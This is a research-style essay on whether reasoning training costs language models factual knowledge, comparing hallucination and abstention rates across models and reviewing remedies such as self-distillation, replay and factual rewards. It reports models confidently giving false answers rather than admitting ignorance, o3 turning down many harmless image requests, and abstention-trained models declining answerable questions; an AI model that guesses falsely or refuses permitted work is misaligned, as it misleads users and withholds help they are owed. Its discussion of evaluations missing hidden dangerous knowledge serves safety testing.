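OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less factual knowledge. That explains its 36% accuracy, but a model with less knowledge has more reason to decline to answer, and o4-mini declined less often than o1. Its results suggest that it both has less knowledge and is worse at declining when it lacks the answer.

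Whether o3's behaviour was a step backwards depends on how much harm a false answer does. On PersonQA, o3 is better than o1 if a false answer does less than about 70% as much harm as a right answer does good (12 divided by 17). A false answer may do that little harm in a quiz, but hardly in a background check on a named person.

### Knowledge tests before release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed tests of o3 and o4-mini before their release and determined that neither reached the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. Decisions like this depend partly on what a model fails to do, but a failure is poor evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

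According to *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026), developers typically assume that a model which gives a false answer lacks the facts. Calderon and colleagues' results, on which the article is based, show that this assumption is often wrong, and Deeb and Roger's retraining test shows the same for facts that a model seemed to have unlearned. An evaluator who turns thinking off, or who doesn't try retraining, could therefore underestimate what a determined user might get out of the model. These results are good evidence about failed answers in general, but they don't show whether reasoning training makes such answers less informative.

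Declining to answer also makes a model look more ignorant than it is. If o1 and o3 had the same knowledge, a test that counted only o1's correct answers would have missed up to 12 of the 59 facts that o3 gave per 100 questions, though some of the 12 may have been lucky guesses. Training that makes a model guess more can make it less reliable for users but also make its hidden knowledge easier to find. Training it to admit ignorance could have the opposite effects. An evaluator looking for dangerous knowledge should therefore ask for the model's best guess even when it declines to answer, and compare its accuracy with chance.

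METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, tested how well early versions of o3 could act on their own. According to OpenAI's summary, METR warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances about a model's safety by testing it once it is fully trained. It suggested testing models during development and allowing for "elicitation gaps", the differences between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better prompting or further training. The warning applies at least as well to tests of stored facts.

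### Refusals of harmful requests

Although o3 declined far fewer factual questions than o1, it refused harmful requests about as often. On the harder of OpenAI's two sets of harmful requests, both models gave safe responses 92% of the time. On prompts that people had written to get around the safeguards, o3 gave safe responses 100% of the time and o1 97%. Within the harder set, o3 did worse than o1 on threatening hate speech (82% against 91%) but better on instructions for self-harm (100% against 85%). Refusing harmful requests and declining questions whose answer is unknown seem to be separate behaviours, and training can change one without the other.

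The comparison is weak evidence about reasoning training in general. OpenAI trained its o-series models to reason explicitly about its safety rules, a method it calls deliberative alignment. This training directly supported their refusals, and a model trained only on mathematics and code would lack that support.

The card also compares o3 with GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, on image requests that people had chosen to be difficult. Together, refusals and OpenAI's other safeguards kept 98% of o3's results safe and 96% of GPT-4o's. But o3 complied with only 55% of the harmless requests, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. OpenAI describes the two as performing at parity, although o3 turned down more than three times as many harmless requests. The reasoning model refused more here, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute that to reasoning training.

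To measure how harmless reasoning data affects refusals, researchers would have to give one model the same harmful requests before and after training it on mathematics or code, with no safety examples in the training data. OpenAI's comparisons don't do this, and neither does a public index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced in *Toward a safer future* (December 2026). The index scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks. It should help outsiders notice a model with weak refusals, but they can't use it to identify which stage of training was responsible.

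### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis also made AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 original questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Jackson and colleagues gave the models no search tools and told them in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The hallucination rates therefore measure how often a model guesses despite this instruction. Most users never give it, so they may see more guessing.

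Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 1.1 in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. Rates from the two versions aren't comparable. For example, Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 15% on the older questions and 4% on the newer ones.

The next table uses version 1.1. As before, the hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not get fully right.

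| Model (reasoning effort) | Right (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | about 57 | about 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 65 to 79 | 59 | 12 to 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65 | 50 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 11 | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 4 | about 2 |

The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the scores for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The approximate figures follow from a net score that the firm also publishes, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If $a$ is the share that Opus 5.5 got right, half of the remaining $1-a$ were wrong, and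 its net score was 48, so

$$a-0.5\,(1-a)=0.48,\qquad a\approx 0.65$$

GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2, which puts it somewhere between 65% and 79%.

The hallucination rate alone would be a bad guide to choosing a model. Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer, but it gives fewer false answers in total than Opus 5.5 because it knows more of the answers. Argon gives a false answer to only about one question in 50, but it leaves half the questions unanswered or only partly answered. In Artificial Analysis's September 2026 ranking on the older questions, MiniCPM5-1B with reasoning off had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model that small presumably knows few of the answers and declines to answer almost all the other questions.

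Even so, reasoning training doesn't inevitably make a capable model guess. Argon is a reasoning model, and it has a low rate while still getting nearly half of these hard questions right.

This behaviour can change a lot between successive models from one company. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that, on the older questions, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points to 63%. False answers fell from about 38% of all questions to about 19%, roughly the reverse of what happened between o1 and o3.

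A change in how often a model abstains can easily look like forgetting, as Google's models show. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon got 50% of the older questions right, five points fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Argon declined or only partly answered about 42% of the questions. If it could have guessed one in eight of these correctly, it would have matched Gemini 3.1 Pro.

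On the newer questions, Carbon's share of right answers was ten points higher than Argon's, and its share of wrong answers was only two or three points higher. Roughly four in five of its additional answers were right, twice the proportion among the additional answers o3 gave compared with o1. Guessing more often is unlikely to produce such a high proportion. Carbon probably has more factual knowledge than Argon, or else Argon had been declining many questions it could have answered.

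### Reasoning effort and differences between companies

Artificial Analysis lists some models at several levels of reasoning effort. The weights are the same at each level, so these comparisons isolate the effect of longer thinking. Fable 5.2's accuracy rises only from 77% at high effort to 79% at maximum, with 12 or 13% of answers wrong throughout. The listing allows for a fallback model, which may have answered some of the questions. GPT-6 Astra's net score on the older questions was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up.

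The effect on Gemini 4 Carbon is larger and harmful. Its hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high. A longer trace may produce more possible answers, and the model may then give one instead of declining. This would fit *AbstentionBench*, where longer thinking didn't improve abstention. But the two rates come from different dates, and without Carbon's accuracy at medium effort we can't tell how many more questions it answered correctly at high effort.

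Less thinking doesn't necessarily make a model cautious, either. Jackson and colleagues grouped GPT-5 at its minimal setting, where it reasons very little, with the models that had high accuracy and a strong tendency to guess. It also guessed often at high effort, so its readiness to answer doesn't seem to come mainly from its reasoning trace. Reasoning training could be the cause, but so could anything else OpenAI did to the weights.

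Comparisons between companies are even harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon differ in their pretraining text, probably in size, and in whatever rewards their developers gave for declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not consistently less prone to hallucinate. They also note that they used GPT-5 to write and filter the original questions, which may have helped or hurt OpenAI's models relative to others.

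The hallucination rates are also hard to compare because each model's rate covers only the questions it missed, which were 21% of the questions for Fable 5.2 and 52% for Argon. The questions Fable 5.2 missed are presumably harder on average, which may make it easier or harder for a model to detect gaps in its knowledge.

### Whether anyone would notice

Outsiders could notice the change in o3 because OpenAI published both accuracy and hallucination rates and commented on the difference. Accuracy alone would have shown a 12-point improvement on PersonQA and no sign of a problem. But the card's section on hallucination compares only finished models. It includes no measure of confidence, separate count of abstentions or results for o3 from before its reasoning training. Outsiders could therefore see that o3 guessed more than o1, but they couldn't tell why.

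AA-Omniscience doesn't fill all these gaps. Jackson and colleagues present it as a measure of "knowledge calibration", but it records whether a model answers, not how confident the model says it is. Suppose a model used to give its wrong answers with 60% confidence and now gives every answer with 95%. If it answers and declines the same questions as before, its AA-Omniscience scores won't change, even though users have lost their best guide to which answers need checking.

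Totals can also hide a loss in one subject. None of the models Jackson and colleagues tested led in all six fields, and a model could get worse at law while improving at software engineering. An overseer who needs the model for legal work would have to check its results in law.

Developers do now have some public incentive to watch for guessing. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. Consider a model that gets 60% of the questions right and declines the rest. If it attempts one more question, a right answer counts towards its accuracy on all questions, while a wrong answer counts against it only among the 40% it had missed. With chance $p$ of being right, the attempt raises its overall score on average only if

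$$10\,p>\frac{5\,(1-p)}{0.4},\qquad p>0.56$$

With accuracy alone, the threshold would be zero.

Developers could easily check whether reasoning training is responsible by asking the same questions, with the same prompt, of versions saved before, during and after that training. Jackson and colleagues publicly released 600 of the original questions, and on version 1.1 the net scores for public and private questions have a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models. A set of 600 questions is enough to detect a large change in guessing but not a subtle loss of knowledge, because a score near 50% has a standard error of about two points. Jackson and colleagues warn that the set is also too small to judge single fields.

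Public tests now cover two of the four things people rely on, refusals and abstention, in finished models, so a large change in either would probably come to light. The tests discussed here would not reveal a loss of useful confidence, or show that a model had kept dangerous knowledge it no longer gives when asked.

### Whether search makes memory less important

One reply to these worries is that models can now search the web. A model that has lost a fact, such as where Zijah Sokolović was born, can look it up, and the user can check the answer against the page it finds, which isn't possible when the model answers from memory. o3 could browse the web, so people who let it search may have seen fewer false answers than its PersonQA score suggests.

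The reply is reasonable for plain factual questions, but a model also needs knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a query about "MCP" in a context where it clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get irrelevant results. This point is supported only by an illustration, not an experiment, and a model could often correct itself after reading the first results. The problem is probably worse when the model doesn't know that a relevant fact exists. A model advising on a contract won't search for a recent court decision if nothing in the question suggests there is one.

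The benefit of search also depends on how well the model detects gaps in its knowledge, unless the developer makes it search every time, which takes more time and money. As an invented example, suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions from memory, detects only 10 of its 50 gaps, and guesses wrongly on the rest. If nine in ten searches succeed, it gets 59 questions right. A second model that can answer only 40 from memory but detects 50 of its 60 gaps gets 85 right, because it searches for many more of the answers it lacks.

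For this reason Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may work well with search tools. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%. They argue that models with a poorer sense of their own knowledge may search when they don't need to and fail to search when they do.

Search therefore compensates better for the loss of rare facts than for the loss of calibration or abstention. If reasoning training only made a model forget facts like the birthplaces of minor officials, a search tool would make up for most of the loss. But the model might never use the tool if training also made it overconfident about those facts. AA-Omniscience doesn't measure how often this happens, because it doesn't let models search. A better test would use the same questions, make search optional,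 and count how often each model searched on the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

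## Whether the loss can be avoided

If a small change to training lets a model learn to reason without losing facts, the loss comes from the training method rather than from reasoning itself. Researchers have tried constraining a model's outputs, weights, training data and rewards. Most of these remedies work in the experiments that introduced them, but few of those experiments involved both reasoning training and factual recall.

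### Constraining the outputs

Kaplan and colleagues, who showed that learning new facts can damage similar old ones, also tested a way to prevent the damage. In what they call self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier copy of the student. They trained the model for one pass on facts it already knew, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. Then they trained it on a mixture of known and unknown facts to minimise

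$$L=T+\lambda D$$

$$D=\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\text{KL}(q_j\,\|\,p_j)$$

Here $T$ is the ordinary task loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the correct next token. The distillation loss $D$ measures how far the model's predictions are from those of the frozen copy. At each of the $n$ token positions in an example, both produce a score for every possible next token. Dividing the scores by a temperature $\tau$ and applying the softmax function turns them into probabilities, $q_j$ for the copy and $p_j$ for the model at position $j$. $D$ is the KL divergence between the two, averaged over the positions and multiplied by $\tau^2$.

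$\lambda$ sets how much this counts relative to the task. Kaplan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and the temperature $\tau$ to 0.5. A temperature below 1 exaggerates differences between probabilities, turning 60%, 30% and 10% into about 78%, 20% and 2%, so the copy's leading answers matter most. The factor $\tau^2$ offsets the temperature's effect on the size of the updates.

On a new fact, the two losses pull in different directions. Take a temperature of 1 for simplicity, and suppose the copy gives each answer $y$ the probability $q_y$. For a new fact with answer $a$, the total loss is lowest when the model gives that answer the probability

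$$p_a=\frac{1+\lambda q_a}{1+\lambda}$$

and every other answer $\lambda q_y/(1+\lambda)$. Suppose the copy placed the invented town of Bergadena in Italy with 60% probability and in Greece with 10%, and the answer in the training data is Greece. With $\lambda=1$, the model settles at 55% for Greece and 30% for Italy. It gives the new answer but keeps half of its old leaning towards Italy. Ordinary training would keep pushing Italy towards zero, and part of that push would spill over to real cities such as Milan.

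A larger $\lambda$ can stop the model from learning the fact. If $\lambda$ is 1.5 and the copy gave Italy 90% and Greece nothing, Italy stays ahead of Greece, 54% to 40%. Kaplan and colleagues found that a $\lambda$ of 1.5 reduced forgetting but made the model much slower to learn new facts.

With the usual settings, the 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy on well-known facts left out of the training ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points under ordinary fine-tuning. It learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary fine-tuning. Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights ended at about 95% on the old facts instead of 85 to 86%. When the small model trained on Alpaca's general instructions, its accuracy on well-known facts ended 1.7 points below its peak instead of 7.4. Another model rated its responses to 200 instructions about the same as those after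 ordinary fine-tuning.

Self-distillation protected some kinds of facts but not others. On facts the small model answered correctly under only some prompts, accuracy ended at about 58% with self-distillation and 43% without it. On facts the model never gave as its first choice, self-distillation made almost no difference (13% with it and 14% without). These barely accessible facts are probably the closest in the experiment to long-tail facts.

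Self-distillation also requires running the frozen copy at every training step. How much it would reduce reasoning performance is unknown, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only non-reasoning models that gave short answers. A copy saved before reasoning training would assign low probability to long reasoning traces, so the penalty would discourage the model from learning to produce them. Kaplan and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when they saved the copy before the model had learned the question format. The model learned new facts more slowly and did worse on old ones. Saving the copy after a short first round of training on reasoning traces might help.

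A harder problem is that the penalty applies only to the training examples. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, those examples were facts of the same kind as the ones the model might forget, but keeping a model's predictions steady on algebra problems may do little to preserve its memory of birthplaces. The KL penalty that many developers already use in reinforcement learning has the same weakness.

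Researchers have tried a different kind of self-distillation on reasoning, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that is also shown extra material, such as a correct solution. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* that its benefits in mathematics are inconsistent. They reversed the method, pushing models of 4 to 30 billion weights away from the teacher, and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning in a tenth to a half of the training steps. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) suggests that one reason for the poor results is that a model that no longer writes down its doubts may commit too early to a wrong idea. Kaplan and colleagues' teacher has no such extra information, so these results aren't direct evidence against their method, but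 they do show that pulling a reasoning model towards a copy of itself can harm its reasoning.

### Constraining the weights

A simpler approach is to freeze some of the weights. These models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Kaplan and colleagues trained only one type of layer while freezing the other, and also tried several methods that limit how the weights can change. The table shows the small model's results, with each penalty at its best setting.

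| Method | Accuracy on old facts (%) | New facts learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 78.2 | 94.1 |
| Attention layers only | 93.1 | 1.0 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Penalty on distance from the saved copy's weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| Low-rank updates (LoRA) | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

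Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. It still learned the question format, answering 94.6% of the familiar training questions correctly. When Kaplan and colleagues trained parts of the feed-forward layers instead, the model learned between 9% and 24% of the new facts and ended with 88 to 92% accuracy on the old ones. Freezing parts of the model therefore seems to help mainly by limiting how many new facts it learns. That would suit a developer who wants to teach reasoning and doesn't care about new facts.

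However, the models with 7 and 8 billion weights forgot old facts even when only their attention layers could change. To protect those facts, Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to one weight matrix in each attention layer. They did not test whether a model can learn long mathematical reasoning with so few trainable weights.

The penalties, weight decay and elastic weight consolidation, saved only two to five points. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, while elastic weight consolidation resists changes to the weights that seem most important for old knowledge. Measuring that importance properly requires the old training data, so Kaplan and colleagues estimated it from a sample of well-known facts. With a much stronger penalty, accuracy on old facts rose to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones. LoRA trains small add-on matrices instead of the full set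 of weights.

These weak results fit Kaplan and colleagues' memory model, in which the harm to a fact depends on the direction of a weight change as well as its size. In a related experiment with invented places, they tracked a language model's internal representations of real places. These drifted by about 11% under ordinary fine-tuning and about 5% under self-distillation. A penalty on weight changes barely reduced forgetting.

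Developers can also leave the training alone and afterwards average the new weights with the old:

$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{post}}$$

Averaging two models' weights takes almost no compute, but it doesn't average their behaviour. For example, if a network's output is the product of two weights, the settings (1, 6) and (6, 1) both give 6, but their average, (3.5, 3.5), gives 12.25.

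Harmon and colleagues tried merging on two reasoning models and a coding model, each with about 7 billion weights. Mixing in even a small share of the old weights made the coding model perform worse and OpenThinker3 much worse. The older OpenThinker improved slightly overall but lost a moderate number of answers it had previously got right. Harmon and colleagues suggest that merging may need more than two versions of a model, since successful earlier work often combined eight or more, or that the old and new weights had drifted too far apart. Three models are too few to rule out merging, but it isn't yet a dependable remedy.

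### Mixing in general examples

Another remedy, called replay, mixes examples of older skills into the new training. Phan, Yang and colleagues tested it in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) during reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They used versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion weights that accept images as well as text. The replayed tasks included finding a described object in a picture and reading printed text.

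The difficulty is deciding how much each objective should count. Phan and colleagues adjust the weights during training, using each objective's average loss over the last ten steps, $\mu_k$, and over the ten steps before those, $\tilde\mu_k$. With $\sigma_k$ for how much the loss fluctuated over this period, objective $k$ gets the priority

$$s_k=\frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k}+\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k}$$

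and a weight proportional to $e^{s_k/5}$. An objective counts for more while its loss is falling or unstable and for less once it has levelled off. The reward for using the right answer format, for instance, soon levels off, while the reward for correct answers keeps fluctuating.

| Test, 7-billion-weight model | Before training | Reasoning data only | Replay, equal weights | Replay, adjusted weights |
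|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects (LISA) | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| Reading text (OCRBench v2) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.7 |
| Mathematics (MathVision) | 9.5 | 24.9 | 22.1 | 25.1 |
| Mathematics (MathVerse) | 26.3 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 40.8 |

Replay with equal weights prevented the fall in object-finding but reduced the gain in mathematics. With adjusted weights, the model kept both its object-finding ability and its gain in mathematics. Adding a KL penalty to equal-weight replay did not preserve any more object-finding ability, and it lowered a score on university-level questions from 31.9 to 29.6.

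The size of the gain is somewhat surprising, because late in training the adjustment gave the accuracy reward only about 6% more weight, with a priority of about 1.3 compared with about 1.0 for the format reward. The differences were larger early on, and small ones can add up over 500 steps, but only repeated runs could confirm that the weighting explains the gain.

Replay also had few losses to prevent in this experiment. Training on reasoning data alone raised scores on seven of the nine tests, and only the LISA score fell by a large amount. The replayed data included many object-finding exercises, so the result shows that practising a skill preserves it. Phan and colleagues did not test recall of facts without images.

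Facts are harder to preserve by practice, because rehearsing one person's birthplace does not rehearse another's. Developers could replay ordinary pretraining text, as OpenAI did when it trained InstructGPT, an early chat model, but a small sample would miss most rare facts. If they replay one in every thousand pretraining documents, a fact that appears in ten thousand documents will almost certainly come up, while a fact that appears in ten has only about a 1% chance. Replaying a set of well-known facts could even do harm, since training on such facts alone, in a control run by Kaplan and colleagues, made the model worse at the facts it knew least securely.

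*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out a more basic obstacle to replay, which may require old training data that is no longer available. This affects anyone who builds on an open model whose developers never released its pretraining text.

### Rewarding true statements

To discourage false statements in reasoning traces, Li and Ng add a reward for each step. A checker model compares every sentence $z_j$ of the trace with Wikipedia passages about the question. The sentence earns $r_j=1$ if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. For a trace with $N$ sentences, the total reward is

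$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

A trace earns 1.25 if its answer is correct and, of its four sentences, two are supported, one is contradicted and one is neither. If that score is above the group's average, the update makes the tokens in the contradicted sentence less likely and the trace's other tokens more likely. If a trace scores below average, the update makes its supported sentences more likely.

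Under this rule, the strength of the update depends on how far the trace is from the group's average. As a side effect, a true sentence in a trace far below average is reinforced more strongly than one in a trace slightly above average.

Li and Ng trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B using the ordinary reward for 8,000 mathematics problems and the new reward for 2,000 factual questions. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on HaluEval rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mixture did worse on both MATH-500 and HaluEval, so the factual reward did not visibly harm reasoning. But when they used 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000, accuracy in mathematics fell and HaluEval results did not improve.

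This reasoning training was light compared with that of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples and which scores 92.8% on MATH-500. The method also needs reference passages for every factual question, and a true but obscure statement gets no credit if the passages don't mention it. Neither TruthfulQA nor HaluEval tests recall of rare facts, so the results show that reasoning became more truthful but don't show that the model retained more of its knowledge.

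Ma and Hewitt came closer to testing retention. They took GPT-OSS-20B, which had already been trained to reason, and trained it further by rewarding correct trivia answers. Its TriviaQA score rose by ten points, its Natural Questions score from 30.7% to 34.9%, and its accuracy in mathematics from 80.9% to 83.9%. The reward therefore seems not to have harmed reasoning, at least in this model.

The traces grew slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, but their reasoning didn't clearly improve. Often the right answer just appeared sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model brought up Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model named Rudyard Kipling immediately. This fits the view that the facts were stored but hard to retrieve.

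Training the model to imitate bare answers to the same trivia questions instead lowered its TriviaQA score to about 26%, well below the 45% it had scored when Ma and Hewitt made it skip its reasoning. Training it to imitate its own correct reasoning traces raised the score, but only to 63.8%.

On SimpleQA, the reward raised the score only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues' smaller models, trained with a similar reward, showed no consistent gain on that test either. It is also unclear whether the earlier reasoning training had made the recovered answers harder to reach.

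### The cost of training a model to abstain

A reward that includes the model's stated confidence can make that confidence more accurate, and it usually lowers mathematics scores by no more than three points. Teaching a model to decline when it doesn't know seems to reduce performance more.

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. Of these, 300 concern features documented only after a cut-off date, such as how much protection copper horse armour gives. The other 700 can be answered from an older copy of the game's wiki. For each question, the model sees five passages from the older copy but may also use what it remembers. An abstention counts as correct only if the model says it lacks the information, not if it asserts, for example, that copper horse armour doesn't exist.

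Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a version trained to abstain, did so on 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. About three in five of its abstentions (roughly 395 of 663) were therefore on answerable questions. At most 63 of those were reasonable, because the five passages missed the relevant text for only 9% of the answerable questions.

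Thakur and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models trained to abstain. All three were only about as good as the best ordinary models at the same level of caution. The training seems to have made them more reluctant to answer without making them much better at telling which questions they could answer.

Supplying the passages worked better than training. Across 40 combinations of model and thinking mode, the rate of correct abstention averaged 17.1% without passages and 56.4% with them. In 33 of the 40, the models also attempted more of the answerable questions. But when models could request further passages, the rate fell to 46.4%, apparently because loosely related text led them to answer.

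The abstention-trained models had 3 and 7 billion weights, and the comparison always included retrieved passages. A larger model answering from memory might achieve a better trade-off, as Google's Gemini 4 Argon seems to, but Google hasn't published enough about its training method to show how it did this or what the model lost as a result.

### Which losses look avoidable

Damage from learning new facts that resemble old ones looks largely avoidable, at least when the model knew the old facts well. Self-distillation would be most useful for student models trained on a teacher's medical or scientific traces, where this interference is most likely. Overconfidence also looks avoidable, since changing the reward reduces it with little loss of reasoning ability. Rewarding factual answers can improve a model's access to moderately common facts even after it has learned to reason. These findings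 don't suggest that a model must give up factual knowledge to reason well.

The evidence that the loss can be avoided is much weaker for rare facts. Self-distillation did nothing for the least accessible facts, rewards for correct answers barely changed SimpleQA scores, and Phan and colleagues' replay experiment didn't test factual recall. Nobody has yet shown that any of these remedies preserves rare facts through long reasoning training in a large model. Self-distillation is probably the best candidate for such a test, because it needs no old training data. Researchers would have to apply it while a model learns from long traces, then check both the model's mathematics and its recall of facts sorted by popularity, since a remedy that preserved rare facts but left the model poor at mathematics would not settle the question.
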